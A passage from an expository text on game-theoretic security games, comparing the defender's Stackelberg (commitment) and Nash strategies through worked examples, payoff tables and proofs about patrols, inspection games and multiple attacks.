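The defender's own payoffs therefore have no effect on which strategies are Nash strategies for her. Suppose a catch at target 3 becomes worth 300 to her instead of 3. She still covers each target with probability 1/3, but the attacker now attacks targets 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 300/451, 150/451 and 1/451. He attacks target 3 so rarely that a patrol there is worth no more to her than a patrol elsewhere.

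To find a Nash strategy, the defender has to estimate what the targets are worth to the attacker, but not what they are worth to her. The attacker does need to know what they are worth to her to work out his own equilibrium mixture. Korzhyk and colleagues consider this a demanding assumption in practice and suggest that it may help explain why the deployed systems use the Stackelberg model, in which he only needs to know her probabilities.

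The result also makes Nash equilibria easier to compute. The defender's part is the solution to one optimization problem: minimize *v*, subject to the attacker getting at most *v* at every target. Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, proved that how hard this is depends on which assignments of patrols she can make. For any fixed set of assignments, a fast algorithm for one of the following tasks gives a fast algorithm for all the others:

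- finding the assignment that covers the most valuable targets, for any given values
- solving zero-sum security games
- finding a Stackelberg strategy
- finding the Nash equilibrium that is best or worst for the defender

For airport checkpoints, the first task only requires picking the most valuable roads. It can be much harder when each patrol covers several targets, because the patrols' schedules may overlap. In general, the task is then NP-hard.

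### Choosing among equilibria

In Chicken, two drivers can crash and both get 0 if each keeps going, as in the equilibrium that favours them. Players in a security game do not have this problem because their equilibria are *interchangeable*, meaning that any equilibrium strategy for the defender forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the attacker.

To prove this, take two equilibria of the security game and reweight the attack in each, which gives two equilibria of a zero-sum game. Equilibria of a zero-sum game are interchangeable, so each defence also forms an equilibrium with the other reweighted attack. Undoing the reweighting turns these new pairs into equilibria of the security game.

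The defender therefore does not have to guess which equilibrium the attacker expects. Whichever equilibrium strategy he plays, all of hers are best responses to it and so give her the same payoff.

His choice can still affect her payoff, however. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with two targets and one patrol:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender, covered** | 1 | 2 |
| **Defender, uncovered** | 0 | 0 |
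| **Attacker, covered** | 1 | 0 |
| **Attacker, uncovered** | 2 | 1 |

The defender's only minimax strategy is to always cover target 1, which gives the attacker a payoff of 1 at either target. If he attacks target 1 with probability *q*, her expected payoff is *q* from covering target 1 and 2(1 − *q*) from covering target 2. Covering target 1 is therefore a best response when *q* is at least 2/3. So there is an equilibrium for every *q* from 2/3 to 1, in which her payoff is *q* and his is 1.

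Xu proved that the defender's equilibrium payoffs fill an interval in this way in every security game, although the interval may be a single point. The proof takes some work because the reweighting does not preserve averages. In the three-target game, for example, it changes nothing if the attacker chooses target 1 or target 3 with certainty, but it turns an even split between them into 1/4 and 3/4. Xu showed that the defender's payoff nevertheless changes linearly with the attacker's mixture, as long as the attacker keeps to equilibrium strategies.

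### Why commitment does not change the strategy

The argument so far does not involve commitment. Committing lets the defender influence where the attacker goes, for example by protecting one target poorly to draw him there. When the subset property holds, it is never best for her to do this if it gives him more than *E\**.

The first thing to show is that a defender with the subset property can lower the coverage of any target without affecting the others. Take the earlier example with coverage of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, where a patrol covers targets 1 and 2 half the time and targets 2 and 3 the other half. To lower target 2 to 0.6, she tells the patrol to skip target 2 on 40% of the occasions when it would have covered it. The patrol then covers

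- targets 1 and 2 with probability 0.3
- target 1 alone with probability 0.2
- targets 2 and 3 with probability 0.3
- target 3 alone with probability 0.2

Coverage of the three targets is now 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. By lowering coverage one target at a time, the defender can reach any combination in which no target has more coverage than it started with.

The rest is a proof by contradiction. Suppose that *c* is a Stackelberg strategy but not a minimax strategy, so that *E*(*c*) > *E\**. Let *T* be the set of the attacker's best responses, the targets that give him *E*(*c*). He attacks whichever of them is best for the defender.

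1. Take any minimax strategy *c\**. Under it, no target gives him more than *E\**.
2. Lower the coverage of every target in *T* until it gives him *E\** + ε, where ε is a positive number small enough that *E\** + ε is still below *E*(*c*). Leave the other targets as they are. The new coverage is *c′ᵢ* = (Aᵘᵢ − *E\** − ε) / *aᵢ* for targets in *T* and *c′ᵢ* = *c\*ᵢ* for the rest.
3. No target has more coverage than it had under *c\**, so the subset property guarantees that the defender can achieve *c′*.
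4. The targets in *T* now give the attacker *E\** + ε, while the others give him at most *E\**. His best responses are therefore still the targets in *T*.
5. Each target in *T* gives him less than it did under *c*, so its coverage must be higher than under *c*. Higher coverage helps the defender, so she now does better at every target he might choose.
6. She therefore prefers committing to *c′* over committing to *c*, which contradicts the assumption that *c* is a Stackelberg strategy.

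So every Stackelberg strategy is minimax, and every minimax strategy is a Nash strategy.

The three-target game illustrates the construction. Suppose the defender wants the attacker to choose target 3, where a catch is worth most to her, and commits to coverage of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. He attacks target 3 and gets 0.8, while she gets 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. If she instead starts from equal coverage and lowers it at target 3 by 0.01, to about 0.323, he still attacks target 3, but she gets about 0.97. This small reduction is enough to make him choose target 3, so reducing coverage there further only lowers her payoff.

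Step 3 fails for air marshals because their service cannot lower coverage of an outbound flight without changing coverage of the return flight. Korzhyk and colleagues consider letting marshals travel as civilians on some flights, but the marshals would have to commit to not intervening in a hijacking, and the attacker would have to believe them, which is hard to arrange. Without the subset property, a Stackelberg strategy may not be part of any Nash equilibrium. Port patrols and checkpoints do have the property.

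When the subset property holds, the defender can therefore play a Stackelberg strategy without knowing whether the attacker has observed her strategy. If he has observed it, she could not have committed to a better one. If he hasn't but plays an equilibrium strategy, hers is still a best response to his.

The case of an attacker who has not watched depends on the strong assumption that he plays a Nash equilibrium. Korzhyk and colleagues treat equilibrium as a natural benchmark for testing whether a Stackelberg strategy still makes sense when the attacker has observed nothing. They do not argue that players who move at the same time ought to play it. An attacker who departs from equilibrium still cannot get more than *E\** on average, but the defender may do badly. If he always attacks target 1 in the three-target game, equal coverage gives her only 1/3, less than the 6/11 she could have guaranteed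 herself.

### When the defender has only one such strategy

Suppose the defender has *K* identical resources, each of which can cover any single target, as with the Los Angeles checkpoints. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that she then has exactly one minimax strategy, provided that no target gives the attacker exactly *E\** when it is fully covered. The same strategy is her only Nash strategy and her only Stackelberg strategy. It covers target *i* with probability

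- *cᵢ* = (Aᵘᵢ − *E\**) / (Aᵘᵢ − Aᶜᵢ) if Aᵘᵢ is at least *E\**
- *cᵢ* = 0 otherwise

This is the smallest coverage that keeps the attacker from getting more than *E\** at that target. Together, these minimum coverages use all *K* resources. Otherwise, the defender could cover every target a little more and hold the attacker below *E\**, which is impossible by the definition of *E\**. (The condition on the payoffs ensures that no target is already fully covered.) Because no resources are left over, the minimum coverages are the defender's only way to hold the attacker to *E\**.

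To find *E\**, she can start with a high value and lower it until the minimum coverages add up to *K*. For the three doors, one patrol is used up when *E\** reaches 1.2, which gives the same coverages as before: 0.6, 0.4 and 0. With a second patrol, she can lower *E\** to 6/11, or about 0.55. The coverages are then 9/11, 8/11 and 5/11, so door C is no longer unguarded.

The attacker's equilibrium strategy is also unique if, in addition, no target gives him exactly *E\** when it is uncovered. He attacks only targets that the defender sometimes covers, each with a probability proportional to 1 / *dᵢ*. At doors A and B, her stakes *dᵢ* are 3 and 2, so the thief attacks A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. In the three-target game, the values of 1 / *dᵢ* are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so the attack probabilities are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11.

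### Nash strategies that are not Stackelberg strategies

If the payoff condition fails, the defender can have Nash strategies to which she should not commit. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with four targets and two patrols, each of which can cover any one target:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defender, covered** | 10 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Defender, uncovered** | 9 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
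| **Attacker, covered** | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Attacker, uncovered** | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The attacker can always get 3 at target 2, even when it is fully covered, so the defender cannot hold him below 3. She holds him to exactly 3 by always covering target 2 and covering target 1 at least two thirds of the time. One patrol is then free for the remaining third. Her strategy is minimax, and therefore a Nash strategy, however she uses that patrol's free time.

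If the defender commits, how she uses the spare time matters. When she covers target 1 exactly two thirds of the time, the attacker is indifferent between targets 1 and 2. With ties broken in her favour, he attacks target 1 and she gets about 9.67. If she covers target 1 more than two thirds of the time, he prefers target 2 and she gets −2. So covering both targets all the time is a Nash strategy but not a Stackelberg strategy.

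The theorem therefore shows that every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy, though she may also have Nash strategies that are not Stackelberg strategies. Conitzer describes Stackelberg strategies in these games as, in a sense, a refinement of her Nash strategies.

The attacker may also behave differently in the two settings even when the defender's strategy is the same. Suppose she covers target 1 exactly two thirds of the time and spends the spare third on target 3. In the Stackelberg outcome, he attacks target 1. In a Nash equilibrium with the same coverage, he must always attack target 2. If he sometimes attacked target 1, she would do better to move the spare patrol from target 3, which he never attacks, to target 1.

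In the three-target game, the payoff condition holds, so equal coverage is the defender's only Nash strategy and only Stackelberg strategy. The Nash equilibrium also requires the attacker to mix over the targets in the proportions 6, 3 and 2. An attacker who has seen her commit can still attack any target, but he doesn't have to mix in those proportions, and if he breaks ties in her favour he always attacks target 3. Commitment can therefore raise her payoff without changing her strategy.

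## The same strategy can pay more when the attacker has seen it

Even in security games with the subset property, commitment can raise the defender's payoff. The theorem is about her strategy, but her payoff also depends on which target the attacker chooses. In the three-target game, she covers each target with probability 1/3 whether or not she commits. She gets 6/11 in the Nash equilibrium, and by committing she can get as close as she likes to 1.

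| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage in both settings | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Defender's payoff from an attack there | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Chance of attack in Nash equilibrium | 6/11 | 3/11 | 2/11 |
| Chance of attack after commitment | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In equilibrium, the attacker has to give the defender no reason to move the patrol, so he most often attacks the target where a catch is worth least to her. Once she commits to equal coverage, she cannot move the patrol, so he can attack target 3 every time.

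### Steering the attacker

The defender does not have to hope that the attacker breaks the tie in her favour. She can take a little coverage from target 3 and split it between the other two:

| Coverage taken from target 3 | Attacker's payoff at target 3 | Attacker's payoff elsewhere | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1 if he picks target 3 |
| 0.02 | 0.687 | 0.657 | 0.94 |
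| 0.05 | 0.717 | 0.642 | 0.85 |
| 0.10 | 0.767 | 0.617 | 0.70 |

A larger shift gives the attacker a clearer reason to choose target 3, which helps the defender if he is careless or has only a rough idea of the odds. She can shift up to about 0.15 before her payoff falls to the 6/11 she would get without commitment.

The shift does not lower her expected payoff if the attacker has not seen her strategy and plays his equilibrium mixture, because a patrol is then worth the same to her at every target.

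The defender does need to be bound to her strategy, because if she knew the attacker would choose target 3, she would rather keep the patrol there all the time and get a payoff of 3. Equal coverage is a Nash strategy, but equal coverage and an attacker who always chooses target 3 do not form a Nash equilibrium.

In any security game with the subset property, the defender's gain from commitment equals her payoff at the target she likes best among the attacker's best responses to her Stackelberg strategy, minus her average payoff over the targets he attacks in equilibrium. The gain is zero if she does equally well at all of these targets, as she does at doors A and B in the zero-sum door game.

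The gain from committing can also grow while both players' equilibrium strategies stay the same. Suppose an insurer pays the defender 11 whenever the attacker chooses target 3, whether or not the patrol is there. Like the sponsor's payment in matching pennies, this does not affect where she wants the patrol. In equilibrium, he attacks target 3 with probability 2/11, so the payment adds 2 to her expected payoff. When she commits, he attacks target 3 with certainty, so it adds 11, and the gain from committing rises from 5/11 to about 9.45.

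### Two targets and an unbounded ratio

Letchford and colleagues constructed a security game with two targets in which commitment multiplies the defender's payoff by as much as one likes. She has one patrol, and ε is a small positive number:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender, covered** | ε | 1 |
| **Defender, uncovered** | 0 | 1/2 |
| **Attacker, covered** | 0 | 0 |
| **Attacker, uncovered** | 1 | 1 |

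The targets are equally attractive to the attacker, so the defender covers each half the time. She much prefers an attack on target 2, where she gets at least 1/2 even if the patrol is elsewhere. But patrolling the attacked target raises her payoff by only ε at target 1, compared with 1/2 at target 2, so she is indifferent between covering the two only if the attacker almost always chooses target 1. With ε = 0.01, he does so 98% of the time, and her payoff is about 0.02.

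If she commits to covering target 1 just over half the time, he attacks target 2 and she gets almost 0.75. That is about 38 times her equilibrium payoff, and the ratio grows without limit as ε approaches zero. The difference of about 0.73 is also large, since her payoffs range from 0 to 1.

In this game, a defender who could not randomize would still get most of the benefit by always guarding target 1, since the attacker would then go to target 2 and she would get 1/2. In a second game by the same researchers, her payoff from an uncovered attack on target 2 is 2ε instead of 1/2, so always guarding target 1 gains her little. With ε = 0.01, she gets about 0.01 without commitment, 0.02 from the best pure commitment and almost 0.51 from the best mixed one. The mixed commitment has the patrol at target 2 about half the time, while keeping that target slightly more attractive to the attacker than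 target 1.

Letchford acknowledges that these results may seem to contradict the theorem that Stackelberg strategies are Nash strategies. He explains that the defender commits to a strategy very close to her equilibrium strategy, chosen so that the attacker's reply is much better for her. If the attacker breaks ties in her favour, she can commit to exactly her equilibrium strategy.

### A limit on the gain

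Commitment cannot help much when the players' interests are almost exactly opposed. Suppose that in every outcome, the two players' payoffs add up to within η of a constant *K*. As before, *E\** is the lowest the defender can make the attacker's best attainable payoff.

1. In every Nash equilibrium of a security game, the attacker gets exactly *E\**. The defender therefore gets at least *K* − η − *E\**.
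2. Whatever she commits to, his best response gives him at least *E\**. She therefore gets at most *K* + η − *E\**.
3. The difference between these two amounts is 2η, so commitment adds at most 2η to her payoff.

The argument does not use the subset property, so it also covers air marshals. The same limit holds in two-player games that are not security games, because an equilibrium never gives the defender less than she could guarantee herself, and that guarantee is also at least *K* − η − *E\**.

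Suppose that in the door game, a successful break-in at door A also does 0.2 of damage to the door. The defender then loses 3.2 there, while the thief still gains 3. The payoffs add up to −0.2 after a successful break-in at A and to 0 otherwise, so η is 0.1 and commitment can add at most 0.2. It actually adds only 0.03, raising the defender's payoff from about −1.23 to −1.20.

The limit can be far above the actual gain. Korzhyk and colleagues give this example, again with one patrol:

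| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender, covered** | 1 | 3 |
| **Defender, uncovered** | 0 | 2 |
| **Attacker, covered** | 0 | 2 |
| **Attacker, uncovered** | 1 | 3 |

The payoffs add up to 1 at target 1 and 5 at target 2, so the limit is 4. But commitment adds nothing, because both players prefer target 2. The attacker goes there anyway, the defender always guards it, and she gets 3, the highest payoff in the game. Commitment can help only if the defender cares which target the attacker chooses and he isn't already choosing the one she prefers.

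The defender can multiply all the attacker's payoffs by whichever positive number gives the tightest limit, since this does not change his behaviour. For example, if a thief values every item at half of what its owner would lose, their payoffs do not add up to a constant. Doubling the thief's payoffs makes the sum constant, which shows that commitment gains the owner nothing.

When the subset property holds, the attacker gets *E\** whether or not the defender commits, so her gain from committing does not come at his expense. In the three-target game, he gets 2/3 either way. In the two-by-two game, by contrast, commitment lowered the follower's payoff from 1 to 0.5.

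### Deterrence

So far the attacker has always attacked something, and the defender could only influence where. If he can also choose not to attack, she may be able to deter him. *Inspection games* are the standard model of this. An inspector with limited resources tries to make sure someone obeys a rule he would like to break. Researchers have applied these games to arms control, tax audits, fare evasion and pollution.

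Suppose an inspector decides whether to visit a factory, and its operator decides whether to obey a pollution rule. An inspection costs her 1. An undetected violation costs her 10, and a detected one costs her 4, including the inspection. The operator gains 2 from an undetected violation and loses 6 if she catches him. Her payoff comes first:

| | Obey | Violate |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect** | −1, 0 | −4, −6 |
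| **Do not inspect** | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |

If she inspects with probability *p*, his expected payoff from a violation is 2(1 − *p*) − 6*p* = 2 − 8*p*. This is zero at *p* = 1/4, the inspection rate in the Nash equilibrium. He violates with probability 1/7, which makes her indifferent between inspecting and staying away. Her expected payoff is −10/7, or about −1.43.

If she commits to inspecting slightly more than a quarter of the time, the operator strictly prefers to obey. Only the inspections then reduce her payoff, which is about −1/4. At a lower rate, he would violate every time and she would get −8.5 at best. The inspection rate is therefore about 1/4 with or without commitment, but commitment stops the violations. The operator's expected payoff is zero in both cases.

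This game doesn't quite fit the earlier definition of a security game, because inspecting an operator who obeys lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 without harming him. The two inspection rates are still equal, because her equilibrium rate must make him indifferent between obeying and disobeying, and that is also the lowest rate that deters him.

Commitment also changes what a harsher penalty achieves:

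| Operator's loss if caught | Inspection rate | Violation rate without commitment | Inspector's payoff without commitment | Inspector's payoff with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1/7 | −1.43 | −0.80 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 1/7 | −1.43 | −0.25 |
| 18 | 0.10 | 1/7 | −1.43 | −0.10 |

Without commitment, a harsher penalty does not reduce violations. The operator's violation rate has to keep the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, so it depends only on her payoffs. She responds to a harsher penalty by inspecting less often, and he still violates one time in seven. With commitment, he obeys at every penalty in the table, and a harsher penalty lets her inspect less often. The penalty can be a fine, or an audit or account ban imposed by an AI company.

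An inspector who has committed to inspecting at random never catches anyone. She would save money by cancelling the inspections, but the operator obeys only because he expects them to continue.

The idea of a committed inspector is older than the work on security games. According to *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), Michael Maschler introduced it in 1966 as "inspector leadership". Rudolf Avenhaus, Akira Okada and Shmuel Zamir studied it under incomplete information in 1991. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) considered inspections that can raise false alarms. The inspector announces her procedures to the inspected party, who then complies under reasonable assumptions. A later survey, *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), concluded that leadership applies naturally to inspection problems.

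Deterrence is less complete when the inspector has to spread a few inspections over many periods and the other player can count them. Von Stengel analyses a game with *n* periods and *m* inspections left, which ends if she detects a violation. Being caught costs the violator *b* times what he would have gained. In equilibrium, she inspects in the current period with probability

*p* = *s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) / *s*(*n*, *m*), where *s*(*n*, *m*) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵐ C(*n*, *i*) · *b*ᵐ⁻ⁱ

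and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *n*. The formula does not depend on how many violations she has missed, so she can follow the schedule without knowing this.

With three periods, one inspection and *b* = 1, the inspector inspects in the first period with probability 1/4. If she doesn't, she inspects in the second with probability 1/3, and otherwise in the third. Von Stengel shows that an inspector who commits can use the equilibrium schedule, and that the other player then obeys as long as the inspector has inspections left.

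Once the inspector has used her only inspection, the attacker can violate without risk. In the example, she uses it before the last period half the time. Commitment still raises her payoff when detected violations harm her too, because he no longer violates when she might detect it.

### When steering fails

Scheduling constraints can make steering impossible, as in the earlier example from Guo and colleagues. Another of their examples has four targets and one patrol, which can cover either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4 alone:

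| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defender, covered** | 1 | 100 | 2 | 30 |
| **Defender, uncovered** | −1 | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| **Attacker, covered** | −1 | −2 | −3 | −8 |
| **Attacker, uncovered** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The defender wants to catch the attacker at target 2. If the patrol covers the first three targets with probability *x*, the attacker gets 1 − 2*x* at target 1, 2 − 4*x* at target 2 and 3 − 6*x* at target 3. Target 3 is better for him than target 2 when *x* is below 1/2, and target 1 is better than target 2 when *x* is above 1/2. Target 2 is among his best responses only when *x* is exactly 1/2, where all three targets give him zero.

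The standard solution sets *x* = 1/2 and assumes that the attacker breaks the tie by attacking target 2, which would give the defender 50. But if he attacks target 1 or 3, she gets 0. Changing *x* slightly doesn't help, because he then strictly prefers one of those two. She does better than 0 by setting *x* just above 9/14, where he prefers target 4 and she gets about 8.8.

If the patrol could skip individual targets, the defender could do much better by setting *x* = 9/14 and having the patrol skip target 2 just often enough to bring its coverage slightly below 4/7. The attacker would then strictly prefer target 2, and she would get about 57. Guo and colleagues prove that steering always works when the subset property holds and the target she wants him to attack has some coverage.

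Their fix for other games starts by ruling out every target that is not inducible, meaning that no defender strategy makes it the attacker's only best response. To test a target, the defender solves a linear program that maximizes the margin by which the attacker prefers it to every other target. The target is inducible if that maximum is positive.

She can use such a strategy to break a tie under any other strategy. Suppose target *t* is tied as his best response under strategy *x* but is his only best response under strategy *x′*. If she plays *x′* with a small probability and *x* otherwise, he strictly prefers *t*, and her payoff from an attack on *t* hardly changes.

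For each inducible target, she then computes her best strategy among those that make the target one of his best responses, and she picks the strategy with the highest payoff. Guo and colleagues call the result an *inducible Stackelberg equilibrium*. If some targets always give the attacker the same payoff as each other, she treats them as a group and assumes that he picks the one that is worst for her. This strategy has the highest *utility guarantee*, which is the best payoff she can secure by playing close to a strategy, even if he breaks any remaining ties against her. In Guo and colleagues' tests, computing it took about as long as computing the standard solution.

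The four-target example depends on the coincidence that the attacker's payoffs from targets 1, 2 and 3 all reach zero at the same value of *x*. If an uncovered attack on target 2 gave him 2.01, the defender could steer him there and get about 50. If it gave him 1.99, target 2 would never be a best response. This fits von Stengel and Zamir's result that tie-breaking makes no difference to the leader's payoff in generic games. But a real defender cannot estimate an attacker's payoffs to within 0.01. Even with 2.01, she would have to keep *x* between about 0.4975 and 0.5025, and he would prefer target 2 by at most 0.005. She would be unwise to plan on getting 50 in either case.

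Guo and colleagues also tested how often the standard solution fails in randomly generated games, using 50 games in each of ten settings. The settings had 400 to 800 targets, three or five patrols and 18 to 30 schedules. In 18% to 38% of the games, depending on the setting, the standard solution overstated the payoff the defender could secure near the recommended strategy. In 4% to 14% of the games, a different strategy guaranteed a higher payoff. The payoffs were whole numbers between −5 and 5, which makes ties and coincidences more likely than finer estimates would.

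In most of the games where the predicted payoff was too high, the recommended strategy was still the best one available. The overestimate can still be costly for an agency that uses the prediction to decide how many patrols to buy.

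## Games in which the two strategies differ

The theorem that a defender's Stackelberg strategies are also Nash strategies assumes that patrols can skip targets, that one attacker hits one target, and that covering the attacked target always helps the defender. If any of these conditions fails, she may have to choose between the two strategies, and the wrong choice can leave her much worse off.

### Patrols that cannot skip a target

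Korzhyk and colleagues show what scheduling can do by changing the patrols in their four-target game and keeping its payoffs. The defender now has one patrol, which covers either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together. The attacker never gets more than 1 at targets 3 and 4, and he can always do better elsewhere, so only the first pair matters to him:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
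| **Defender, covered** | 10 | −2 |
| **Defender, uncovered** | 9 | −3 |
| **Attacker, covered** | 2 | 3 |
| **Attacker, uncovered** | 5 | 4 |

The defender would much rather he attacked target 1, wherever the patrol is. If she covers the first pair with probability *x*, he gets 5 − 3*x* at target 1 and 4 − *x* at target 2, so he prefers target 1 as long as *x* is below one half:

| Coverage of targets 1 and 2 | Attacker's payoff at target 1 | Attacker's payoff at target 2 | Defender's payoff |
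|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.49 | 3.53 | 3.51 | 9.49 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 9.5 if he picks target 1 |
| 0.51 | 3.47 | 3.49 | −2.49 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | −2 |

The defender's best commitment therefore covers the first pair half the time, which gives her 9.5. The other half of the time, the patrol guards two targets that the attacker will not attack. Without commitment, she has no reason to send it there, so she always covers the first pair, the attacker attacks target 2, and she gets −2. The gap is 11.5 in this game, but it can be made arbitrarily large, because adding a positive constant to her payoffs at target 1 widens it without changing either strategy.

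The attacker also gains from her commitment, getting 3.5 instead of 3. Her Nash strategy is still her minimax strategy, because that part of the theorem holds for any schedules. The theorem fails at the step where she lowers the coverage of one target without changing the coverage of the others. If the patrol could skip target 1 on a third of its rounds, she could cover the first pair just as she did with two separate patrols, and the best commitment would again be a Nash strategy.

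In this game, the defender loses much less by wrongly assuming that the attacker observes her strategy than by wrongly assuming that he doesn't. If she covers the first pair half the time and the attacker, having seen nothing, attacks target 2, she gets −2.5, only 0.5 less than her Nash strategy would have given her. If she plays her Nash strategy against an attacker who observes it, she gives up 11.5.

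### Two attacks at once

Now suppose that patrols cover one target each, so the subset property holds, but the attacker can hit two different targets at once. Each player's payoff is the sum over the attacked targets. Korzhyk and colleagues give this example with one patrol:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defender, covered** | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Defender, uncovered** | −11 | −3 | −3 |
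| **Attacker, covered** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Attacker, uncovered** | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The defender loses heavily if target 1 is attacked, and a patrol there reduces the loss only slightly. When the attacker can attack only one target, the defender's only Nash strategy is also her only Stackelberg strategy. She covers targets 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which gives the attacker an expected payoff of 5/3 from attacking any of them.

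When the attacker attacks two targets, the same coverage is still the defender's best commitment. Her main aim is to keep him away from target 1, and with this coverage he stays away if he breaks ties in her favour. Slightly more coverage at target 1 would keep him away however he breaks ties. He attacks targets 2 and 3, and she loses 2.5 at each, for a payoff of −5.

Without commitment, the defender never guards target 1. The attacker must hit at least one of targets 2 and 3 with probability 1/2 or more, so patrolling that target saves her at least 1.5 on average, while patrolling target 1 saves her at most 1. The attacker can work this out, so he always attacks target 1 and splits his other attack evenly between targets 2 and 3. She covers those two with probability 1/2 each and gets −11 − 1.5 = −12.5.

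The theorem no longer applies because the attacker would have to attack one target with a probability above 1. In the equilibrium with one attack, he attacks the targets with probabilities 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, which makes a patrol worth 3/5 to the defender at every target. With two attacks, he would have to double these probabilities to keep her willing to guard target 1, which would mean attacking it with probability 6/5.

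Korzhyk and colleagues turn this into a sufficient condition. Suppose the subset property holds and a strategy is the defender's best commitment both against one attack and against *L* attacks. It is also a Nash strategy against *L* attacks if it is part of a one-attack equilibrium in which each target's attack probability, multiplied by *L*, is at most 1. Three identical targets meet this condition for two attacks, because each is attacked with probability 1/3 in the one-attack equilibrium, and doubling that gives 2/3. Covering them equally is therefore both a best commitment and a Nash strategy, whether the defender faces one attack or two.

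The extra attack can also change the best commitment and leave the Nash strategy alone, as in another of their games:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defender, covered** | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| **Defender, uncovered** | −2 | −10 | −1 |
| **Attacker, covered** | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| **Attacker, uncovered** | 6 | 4 | 3 |

The attacker always hits target 1, and a patrol saves the defender 2 there but at most 1 anywhere else. Without commitment, she therefore guards target 1 all the time, whether he has one attack or two. If he has two, the second goes to target 2 and her payoff is −10. If she commits, she can spend half the patrol's time at target 2, which makes target 3 as attractive as target 2 for the second attack. She then loses 1 at target 1 and 1 at target 3, for a payoff of −2.

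In a third game, the defender's strategy depends on the number of attacks and, when there are two, on whether she commits first. Against one attack, she covers the three targets with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Against two, she covers them with probabilities 1/2, 0 and 1/2 if she commits, which gives her −6.5, and with probabilities 0, 3/4 and 1/4 in the Nash equilibrium, which gives her −14.1. The Stackelberg and Nash strategies coincide again once the attacker can hit every target, because he then has no choice for her to influence.

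Multiple attacks also change which strategy is easier to compute. In ordinary two-player games, the best commitment is easier to find than a Nash equilibrium. *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) proved that finding the best commitment is NP-hard when there are several attacks, and *Security Games* (Korzhyk, 2013) gives an algorithm that finds a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time. These results assume that the total harm is the sum of the harm from each attack. But a second attack may do more damage because of the first, for example by hitting a backup system, and *Additive Security Games* (2022) notes that researchers have studied such games much less.

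### How often the strategies differ

These examples were built to fail, so we can infer little from them about how common failure is. To find out, Korzhyk and colleagues varied the number of attacks, patrols, schedules and targets per schedule, and generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each setting. All payoffs were whole numbers between −10 and 10. For each game, they computed a Stackelberg strategy and then used a linear program to look for an attacker strategy that would form a Nash equilibrium with it.

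With one attack and one target per schedule, they always found one, as the theorem requires. With one attack and schedules of two or three targets, the search generally failed in fewer than 6% of games, and the failures disappeared as the number of schedules grew. This is probably because a defender with many schedules can adjust one target's coverage without changing the rest much. Korzhyk and colleagues find the result encouraging for air marshals, who mostly fly short tours and have many to choose from.

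The strategies differed far more often with two or three attacks than with one, across a wide range of the other settings. Most of the increase came from adding the second attack.

The simulations count mismatches but do not measure the resulting losses. A mismatch that occurs in 3% of games may still matter if the loss is similar to the 11.5 in the four-target game. Random payoffs and schedules may also differ from real ones. For example, an airline's flights come in outbound and return pairs, and the more valuable flights may well share routes. An agency with awkward schedules would do better to run the same linear program on its own game than to rely on the average from the simulations.

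### Coverage that costs more than it saves

In a security game, the defender loses nothing by guarding a target that nobody attacks, but real checks cost money and inconvenience honest people. Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk (2016) point out in *Catcher-Evader Games* that earlier definitions assumed either no such cost or the same cost at every target, and their model lets the cost vary by target.

A cost of this kind can separate the two strategies even when there is only one thing to protect. Take the inspection game, but suppose that a check, which still costs the defender 1, reduces her loss from an attack only from 10 to 9.5. The attacker's payoffs are unchanged:

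| | Refrain | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Check** | −1, 0 | −10.5, −6 |
| **Do not check** | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |

The defender is better off not checking, whatever the attacker does. In the only Nash equilibrium, she never checks, he always attacks, and she gets −10. If she commits to checking slightly more than a quarter of the time, she deters him, as in the original game, and gets about −0.25.

It helps to vary how much of the loss a check prevents:

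| Loss prevented by a check | Check rate without commitment | Attack rate without commitment | Defender's payoff without commitment | Defender's payoff with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.25 | 1/7 | −1.43 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1/2 | −5 | −0.25 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 4/5 | −8 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −10 | −0.25 |

The top row is the original inspection game. An uncommitted defender is willing to check only if the chance of an attack, multiplied by the loss a check prevents, is at least the cost of 1. As checks prevent less loss, the chance of an attack has to rise to keep her willing. If a check prevents a loss of only 0.5, that chance would have to be at least 2, which is impossible, so she stops checking. The same obstacle arises in the first game with two attacks.

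The reweighting argument fails here because it assumes that coverage matters only where an attack happens. Each check lowers the defender's payoff whether or not anyone attacks, so this loss does not scale with the attack probabilities and does not cancel.

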